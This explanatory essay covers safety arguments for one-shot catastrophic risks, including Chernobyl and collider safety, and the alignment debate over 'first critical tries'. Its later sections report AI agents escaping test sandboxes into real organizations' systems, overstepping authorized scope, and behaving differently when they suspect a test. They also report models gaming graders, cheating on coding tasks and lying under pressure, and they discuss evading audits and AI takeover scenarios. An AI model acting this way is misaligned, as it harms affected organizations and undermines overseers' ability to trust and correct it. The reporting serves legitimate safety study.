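Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. Bravo's designers knew the relevant physics but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through an error of calculation, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. (Yudkowsky draws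 on other lost space probes, and on France's Maginot Line, for his own argument about single tries.)

A safety argument for a particle accelerator shows how a flaw can go unnoticed. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York state might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without having destroyed the Moon or stars. One influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

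The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were common or rare. This is like judging the danger of a tsunami by interviewing only survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

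The accelerator case also shows the main difficulty in using the formula, which is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. A faulty argument can still reach a true conclusion, and some mistakes, such as the exaggerated σ in LA-602, make a danger look worse than it is. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative. They also consider the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Teller's fear did have a plausible mechanism, because bombs produce great heat and hot nuclei fuse.

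### Chernobyl: a rule without its reason

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type that Soviet plants had been running for over ten years. Its designers knew some of the relevant theory and had several warnings from experience, but little of this reached the people in the control room.

Cooling water flowed through the core, and some of it boiled. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. Extra steam could therefore speed up the reaction, which produced more heat and still more steam. Other effects limited this feedback at normal power but could fail to do so at low power, especially when few control rods, which absorb neutrons, were in the core.

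The control rods also had a design flaw. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. So an emergency shutdown, which drove all the rods in together, could begin by increasing the power. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

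*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, also known as INSAG-7, describes how much the designers knew. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had pointed to the instability. A 1980 study by a Soviet design institute found that the reactor was less stable with fewer rods in the core, and that its power could become very uneven at low levels. In 1983, tests at a new reactor in Lithuania and at the Chernobyl reactor itself revealed the fault in the rods. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently many people thought the conditions in which the fault would matter could never occur.

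The designers' knowledge also had a large gap. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, found no calculations of how steam affected the reaction below half power. No rule forbade operators from running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts of heat, although Soviet experts had told the IAEA in 1986 that such a rule existed.

After the Leningrad accident, Soviet authorities required operators to shut the reactor down if the "operating reactivity margin" fell below 15, meaning that the rods still in the core absorbed fewer neutrons than 15 fully inserted rods would. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to leave them enough rods to keep the power even across the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This was a half-true theory, like those that students passed on in the wheel experiment. Operators who believed it would expect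 a low margin to make the reactor harder to control, but not to make steam more dangerous or turn the emergency shutdown into a hazard.

They also had no convenient way to check the margin. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. No alarm sounded when the margin was too low. At very low power, the operators could not rely on the sensors inside the core and had to judge what was happening there largely by experience.

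On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts or more, but the power fell to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and they had withdrawn most of the control rods to keep the reaction going. They went ahead with the test. Nuclear Engineering International reports a later calculation that the margin was then about eight rods. Just over a minute later, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. The Soviet commission calculated that with a margin of seven rods, a shutdown would have sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

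The IAEA report concludes that the rods were probably a decisive factor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Investigators still disagree about who was to blame. Soviet experts at first blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's advisers moved most of their criticism to the design, but still faulted the staff for changing the test on the spot. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, blamed the design alone, but he had been the senior officer on duty and had gone to prison for the accident. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that both the designers and the IAEA's experts overemphasize the operating margin.

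Telling the operators the reason for the 15-rod rule might not have been enough. Women in Bandundu kept selling and eating briefly soaked cassava after health workers had warned them about konzo, even though they knew how many nights they had soaked the roots. The operators did not know that a low margin was dangerous, and they probably did not know how low theirs was. Less than seven weeks after the explosion, Soviet authorities announced that they would double the minimum to 30 rods, recalculate the margin every five minutes and restrict operation below 700 megawatts. They could act this quickly because engineers had proposed many of the remedies years earlier.

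### When a calculation can replace a trial

A calculation is most trustworthy when the laws behind it are known to hold in the conditions it covers. Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by rechecking his arithmetic. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere knew the relevant laws but lacked a measurement, and the size of a nitrogen nucleus gave them a reasonable upper limit for it.

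A device's behavior is also harder to predict when more of its parts affect one another. The Manhattan Project's uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers trusted it enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. The plutonium bomb depended on many explosive charges squeezing a core evenly, so they tested it at Trinity first. An RBMK reactor core was seven metres high and nearly twelve across, and distant parts of it could behave almost like separate reactors. Engineers needed three-dimensional computer models to predict this, which became available only shortly before the Chernobyl accident.

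Large margins protect people even when an argument is wrong. In the formula, they reduce P(*X* | not *A*), because most mistakes are smaller than the margin. A 2.5-fold error made Bravo a disaster, while Trinity would have been safe even if the estimate of the energy needed to ignite the air had been a million times too high.

Independent checking reduces P(not *A*). When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments against this. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If it neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed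 dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Arguments by the same people, or from the same theory, may share a mistake, so the chance that they all fail can be much higher than if they were independent. The Soviet Union had no regulator strong and independent enough to challenge the RBMK's design. The IAEA advisers thought an outside review would surely have found the faults. Engineers had already found the fault in the control rods, but nobody outside the design organization could make the chief design engineer fix it.

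## Alignment researchers on whether early lessons carry over

The designers of bombs and reactors could calculate from physical laws, and they still made serious mistakes. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what an AI will do, so alignment researchers learn mostly by studying existing AIs. Many of these researchers accept that running an AI able to defeat humanity would be a critical try, but they disagree about how much of what they learn from weaker AIs will still hold for that one.

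### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky restated his argument in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). His examples are projects whose makers could not go back and fix a mistake.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio in case something needed fixing. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far, but the new code accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link only partly made up for the fact that nobody could go to the lander and fix it. Similarly, developers can correct an AI after releasing it only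 as long as the means of correction still work.

Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had vacuum chambers for testing, and knew the physics very well. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

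France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. The forts would have been very effective in the First World War. Planners left a gap at the forested Ardennes because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, giving French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 Germany came through the Ardennes too fast for the French to respond, and France fell. Experience of the previous war had made the French generals confident of things that were no longer true.

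As in 2022, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a good deal beforehand but doubts that it will be enough. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and Mars Observer might have failed sooner without them, but people "had not learned enough" to get it to Mars. He counts the whole project as the single try. A shoe company can make many bad shoes before a good one, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business before the money runs out.

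He concludes that developers should not attempt superintelligence with anything like today's methods. A good engineer asked for a contagious virus that reverses ageing would likewise refuse, because nobody understands ageing well enough to begin.

Yudkowsky chose three failures, so his examples show that serious preparation can fail but not how often it does. One reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that a war is a single try for both sides, and one of them often wins. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, gave failure rates for cubesats, very small satellites built from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The rate later fell to about a fifth, which the engineer credited mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design and to new teams that bought parts that had flown before. Experience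 carried over, but a one-in-five failure rate would be intolerable for a project that could kill everyone.

### Before and after an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had made much the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a line quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can test safely only Before, but they must rely on the results After.

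The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of your country. You could first try him out as the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

Researchers might get around this by reading an AI's internal states, or by staging an opportunity to take over that is realistic enough to fool it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the staged opportunity resembled a real one. They would also need a theory of how its thinking would change as it became more capable. Nobody could fully test either theory until an AI had a real chance to take over.

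Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that the two situations differ but questioned whether the differences matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that new conditions are likely to cause failure with AI.

That is a fair criticism of the general argument, but the example of Bob suggests a more specific one. Bob is the same man in the town hall and in the palace, but how much he could gain by misbehaving changes. A machine shipped to Australia gains nothing by working differently there, but an AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can win. An AI that doesn't want power has no such reason, so the danger depends partly on how often training produces AIs that want power and can hide it.

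### What researchers can learn before the critical try

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that AIs might disempower people abruptly, with little chance to resist. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that people cannot learn anything about alignment beforehand. He argued that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and could measure how well they understood the inner workings of an AI. They could also study deception in advance. A deceptive AI might hide every other problem, but if researchers solved deception first, they could then see the others and work on them.

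Christiano also expected a smaller distribution shift than Yudkowsky did. He thought developers could keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increased, so no method would have to handle the whole shift at once. He also thought an AI would have trouble hiding its abilities while it waited for a chance to take over, because training favours systems that do impressive work. He expected that before any AI could invent a decisive weapon, people would have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive, and AIs would already be helping with alignment research.

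This argument is stronger for abilities than for aims, because an AI could do excellent work and still want something its developers do not. Christiano accepted that, at some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training because doing so would preserve their influence.

He was more worried about institutions than about the science. Companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so early failures may not force them to solve it. Similarly, sickness did not stop women in Bandundu from selling cassava they had soaked only briefly.

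Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's framing downplayed trial and error on non-critical tries. He expanded on this in a comment on the 2026 essay. He argued that there will be critical tries, because each level of AI capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. But in his view that chance depends heavily on what people have done beforehand with weaker AIs, such as testing alignment methods, strengthening society's defences and using the AIs for alignment research. This preparation works better if people have more time and use it well, and if the weaker AIs closely resemble the stronger ones.

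Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that his critics had changed the question from whether people can learn enough to whether they can learn anything. Similarly, if Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by explaining that selling paintings brings in money.

The analogy works against anyone who thinks that being able to experiment settles the matter. It works less well against Marks, who claimed that preparation can substantially change the odds and that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best arguments for this. Answering Alice requires an estimate of the sales. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, argued that the real disagreement is over how much of the early learning transfers, and that nothing in the essay could determine this.

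### Whether gradual progress gives more than one attempt

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argued that if AI improves continuously, people will get more than one shot at aligning it. She thought the book's case required a sudden leap to AIs so unlike today's that studying today's would be no help. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable forms its plan during a single night of computing. Collier wrote that most researchers expect smarter AIs to remain similar enough to current ones for current work to be useful.

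Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that current work is relevant but insufficient. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spot too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Lessons from earlier spaceflight would help, but a miss would kill everyone. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people learn something about a related and probably easier problem, but they gain no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms added that weak AIs may avoid scheming because it would not work, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to put much effort into it. He considered this uncertain.

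The asteroid example also illustrates Collier's side of the argument. A single attempt can be quite safe if the practice resembles it closely enough. With decades of warning, people could practise on harmless asteroids, which follow the same laws of motion as dangerous ones. The final mission would still be critical, but nearly everything they had learned would apply to it.

Collier stated her case more carefully in a reply to Harms. She thought gradual progress meant that people *might* be fine, whereas the book claimed that they would certainly die. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, since a takeover might require biological experiments that take a long time however clever the experimenter is. If so, a wide range of AIs could outperform human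 experts but be unable to defeat humanity, and people could learn from their failures. Harms had defined the danger as a superintelligence *capable* of taking over, so his argument does not establish how many failures of highly capable AIs people might survive first.

Boaz Barak, who also works on alignment, made a similar case by imagining each new model as a slightly more capable Bob, with the Bobs rising from intern to manager, mayor and eventually ruler. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in the rest of his work. Barak thought it much more likely that people would see larger and larger failures, so that if everything ended badly, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

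Yudkowsky answered that continuous progress does not close the gap between a failure people can learn from and one that "kills the observer". This is consistent with Barak's prediction, because gradual progress could bring many warnings and make the last survivable failure closely resemble the first fatal one without making the fatal one survivable. Some readers also objected that developers were already seeing failures and only patching them one by one. Barak had allowed for this by admitting that people might explain the warnings away.

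### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes between how likely a failure is and whether people could learn from it. Any act that rests on an assumption is a critical try if the outcome would be disastrous were the assumption false. For example, if a scientist's small experiment near a supervolcano somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake. But this is no reason to worry if there is strong evidence that the experiment cannot cause an eruption.

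Carlsmith points out that people also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. They usually do this by working in safer conditions that are similar enough to teach them what they need to know. He thinks the central worry about AI is that this method may not work, for example because AIs may try to defeat attempts to learn about their motives.

Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid the critical try altogether, by never letting AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds.

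| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humanity | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acting alone | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs working together | With more difficulty, by relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs and by preventing them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seeking power separately within a short time | This is harder still, because the AIs do not need to coordinate |
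| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seeking power separately over a long time | More easily than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Preventing any one AI from being able to take over alone (a unilateral advantage) can create a situation where several AIs could take over together (a coordination advantage). For example, stopping a superintelligent hacker may take another superintelligent AI. If Agents B, C and D are what keeps Agent A from taking over, all four might still be able to do it together. People could try to keep the agents from communicating privately, although Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents.

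AIs could also act at about the same time without any agreement. A war might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one AI's bid for power might prompt others to join in. If two AIs escape human control six months apart, people may have time to contain the first before dealing with the second, but they may not if the escapes are only a few days apart.

Yudkowsky replies that setting AIs to guard one another is itself a plan that has to work the first time. He also expects superintelligences to make deals with one another that suit them better than protecting people would. Even so, a takeover should be less likely if it requires four misaligned AIs rather than one. The benefit depends on how independent the AIs are. If each has a 10% chance of wanting to take over, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four will want to is 1 in 10,000. If all four come from the same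 training process and share any flaw it produces, the chance could be close to 10%.

### When trial and error fails

People in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this method works for alignment, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on how it could fail. Two well-known causes of failure are a sudden jump in capabilities and an AI that deliberately deceives people. Wentworth described several other ways the method could fail that require neither.

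People may remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They stop the software from reporting its errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and training encourages what they rate highly, has the same weakness. In his view, it corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. Henrich's imagined mother made the same mistake with cassava when she removed the bitter taste but left some of the poison.

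People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it in a garage, finds that it works and shares the plans. If nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could be turned into a bomb, successful tests won't prompt anyone to. Expert advice helps only if people can judge it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the work is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

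Some harms also appear too late for a short test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to last for decades to reveal what it did to people. The South Fore faced the same difficulty with kuru, whose symptoms could appear long after infection.

Organizations have always hidden problems from themselves, and Wentworth argues that humanity survived this in the 20th century because people had few ways to wipe out the species, however badly they managed things. His examples also complicate Barak's hope, because people could see a long series of failures and learn only how to stop noticing them. They could sometimes avoid this by checking in other ways. The executive could ask customers about faults as well as watching the dashboard, and AI developers could keep some tests entirely separate from training.

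A proposal published in March 2026 accepts Wentworth's reasoning but treats the success of trial and error as something people can influence. Any plan for aligning superintelligence, whether it relies on theory or experiment, eventually requires developers to take a step that nobody could test. The proposal is to make each of these steps as small as possible by training only models slightly more powerful than the last. Ideally, developers would show that the current model was adequately aligned, and explain why, before training the next. Weaker, trusted AIs, better cybersecurity and preparations for pandemics would limit the damage from failures.

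Smaller steps also mean more steps, so they do not automatically make people safer. Suppose one big step has a 50% chance of ending in a fatal failure. Ten small steps with a 5% chance each still have a total risk of about 40%. If people learn enough along the way to reduce the risk of each step to 0.5%, the total falls to about 5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what people learn and correct between steps, which takes time. The proposal describes competition between developers as the main obstacle and does not claim to solve it.

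### How much carries over

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that "first" and "critical" are both matters of degree. A space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly on its first try, even with new astronauts aboard, while a rocket heading for orbit is much closer to a first try if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere.

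Kokotajlo thinks the first AI able to take over is closer to that rocket, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Engineers can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same weight because the rocket will fly the same way, but a capable AI may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

He also expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AIs will help to build the next. If two of them each had an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%. After allowing for haste, secrecy and poor understanding of how AIs work, he put the chance of failure on the companies' current course at 80% or 90%. He called this a loose way of thinking, not a calculation. He thought that realistic tests that an AI could not recognize as tests would make a try less of a first one, and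 that monitoring and backup defences would make it less critical.

Greenblatt hopes that people can hand alignment research over to AIs that do it well. Early lessons might then only have to hold for AIs somewhat better than human researchers, rather than for superintelligence. Those AIs would still have to align their successors.

Some lessons may be missing from earlier work even when the next step is small. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who developed a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Inventors had been improving steam pumps for decades, but pumps stay in place, so none of them had needed brakes. Cugnot left brakes out and reportedly drove into a wall. He could have added them afterwards, but if the crash had killed everyone, even that easy fix would have come too late. The essay concludes that people would "likely"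 die even if alignment were this easy. Commenters objected that the possibility of a new problem at any step doesn't make one likely at each step.

Researchers have begun to measure how well alignment methods transfer, with mixed results. Anthropic found that a method for reducing deception in one model still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about alignment had less effect on tests that were less like the training, and no measurable effect when the model worked as an agent. Both studies tested alignment methods under a distribution shift, but neither gave the AI a real chance to take over.

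## What failures of AI systems have taught so far

Alignment researchers disagree about how well lessons from weaker AIs will hold for stronger ones, but developers have to learn those lessons first. They had plenty to learn from in 2026, when AI models broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. These failures were survivable because the developers could still investigate them and change their practices.

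### Break-ins during tests

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. Developers usually confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, working as agents, had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

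This prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems.

The review had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, but had overlooked some. Staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no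 others as serious.

In all four cases, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a target believed to be simulated is weaker evidence of bad aims than knowingly attacking a real one, but it can do just as much damage. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will be more careful whenever it thinks it is in a test.

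A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

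Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had published one of its own, so social learning worked quickly here. The January incident is less encouraging. Nobody noticed it for about seven months, although the evidence was in a transcript from the first day.

### A large fall in sandbox violations

Anthropic has also built a test called Siren for this kind of misbehaviour. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox and places something outside it that would help the model finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to a Chinese news report, it includes 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a search, but they never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds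 the first to protect real systems.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The newer model had not become worse at finding weaknesses, and it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

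A stricter count covers only the cases where a model used what it found without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed to. This rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

Anthropic is not sure why the rates fell. Its researchers think new training examples and training tasks with boundaries may have helped, but other factors remain to be identified. This is causal opacity, as with the wood ash in maize dishes. Developers who don't know which change made a model behave better will find it hard to predict whether the improvement will last after the next change.

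Simple precautions helped too. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses and a system that checks actions before they run, the rate of misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic had used Siren to tune one of these precautions, so the precautions may work less well in situations that Siren does not cover. Even zero cases in 1,700 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 570.

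Progress on one kind of failure does not guarantee progress on others. Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic reported that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it was more likely to lie when instructed to.

### A shelved model and ten known failures

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve the earlier model shows that a bad test result can outweigh commercial pressure.

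AIs can also help fix alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

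The ten failures were "well-characterized", as the title says, meaning that people had already noticed them and found a way to measure them. The agents could therefore try a method, check the score and try again, much like the students with the wheel. The experiment cannot show how well agents would deal with a failure that nobody has identified, or with one in a much larger model.

### Behaving well because it may be a test

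The fall in sandbox violations would be less reassuring if newer models were better at recognizing tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Evaluation awareness could in principle account for the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Suppose Mythos 5.2 were just as ready as Mythos 5 to use things from outside the sandbox, but never did so when it suspected a test. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios for the rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%, and AISI's figure is higher than that.

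Other evidence makes this unlikely. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced or changing what it does. Anthropic therefore uses a narrower measure, in which an investigator examines a model's internal states and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Test awareness thus influenced Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 about equally, but on the strict count in the sandbox scenarios, Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources 12.7% of the time and Opus 5.5 no more than 1.6%. The comparison is loose because the audits and sandbox scenarios are different tests, but it suggests that something besides evaluation awareness lowered Opus 5.5's rate.

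These percentages come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), who complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, outsiders cannot tell how much to adjust the published results.

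Training can also make test results misleading by teaching a model to please whoever grades its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

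Normally the grader rewards the behavior the developers intend, so a model that optimizes only for its grade looks just like one that follows their intentions. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving models artificial beliefs. They showed that training can push a model toward optimizing only for its grade, but a run with safety training might turn out differently.

### Judging research that has no score

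Developers hope that AIs will help align their successors, which will require judgement as well as measurement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that judgement in *TASTE* by asking models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match or beat the best model's score about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

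Experts' preferences are not always right, experts disagree with each other fairly often, and 92 pairs is a small sample. Still, the contrast with the ten measurable failures is large. For now, AI agents seem much better at improving a score than at deciding which research is worth doing.

Turning test results into a decision also takes judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Its listed limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would be a distribution shift.

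Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment from its November models was still low. But he described such ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thought this usually led to good decisions. When discussing biological weapons, however, he worried that the method might not reveal in advance when a model is a real leap, because each model is only moderately more capable than the last.

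### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes trial and error as the main method for aligning early AIs whose abilities roughly match those of human experts. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would need to notice when they had got alignment wrong, even if they didn't understand it well enough to get it right on a given attempt.

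The developers start with a model trained on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they audit it with many methods at once, such as examining its internal states and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, perhaps in the training data or a badly designed reward. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once a model shows no warning signs, they release it and keep monitoring it, and they look for the cause again if a warning sign appears. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment isn't working.

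Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It audited partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the fine-tuning.

The plan assumes that if an early AI is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known method can reveal this in time. No single method is reliable enough, but the essay argues that a model would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good ones. It would have to keep any hint of its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal states, and distinguish real opportunities to act on them from many fake ones. The frequent suspicion of tests that AISI found makes this last task easier to imagine, but a model that suspects a test nearly every time has not yet learned to tell which opportunities are real.

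The plan also assumes that developers will succeed after fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes the audits is probably aligned. The essay acknowledges that repeated attempts weaken the second assumption. Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only 1 attempt in 100 does, the chance is about 83%, because the misaligned models that the audits miss outnumber the aligned ones.

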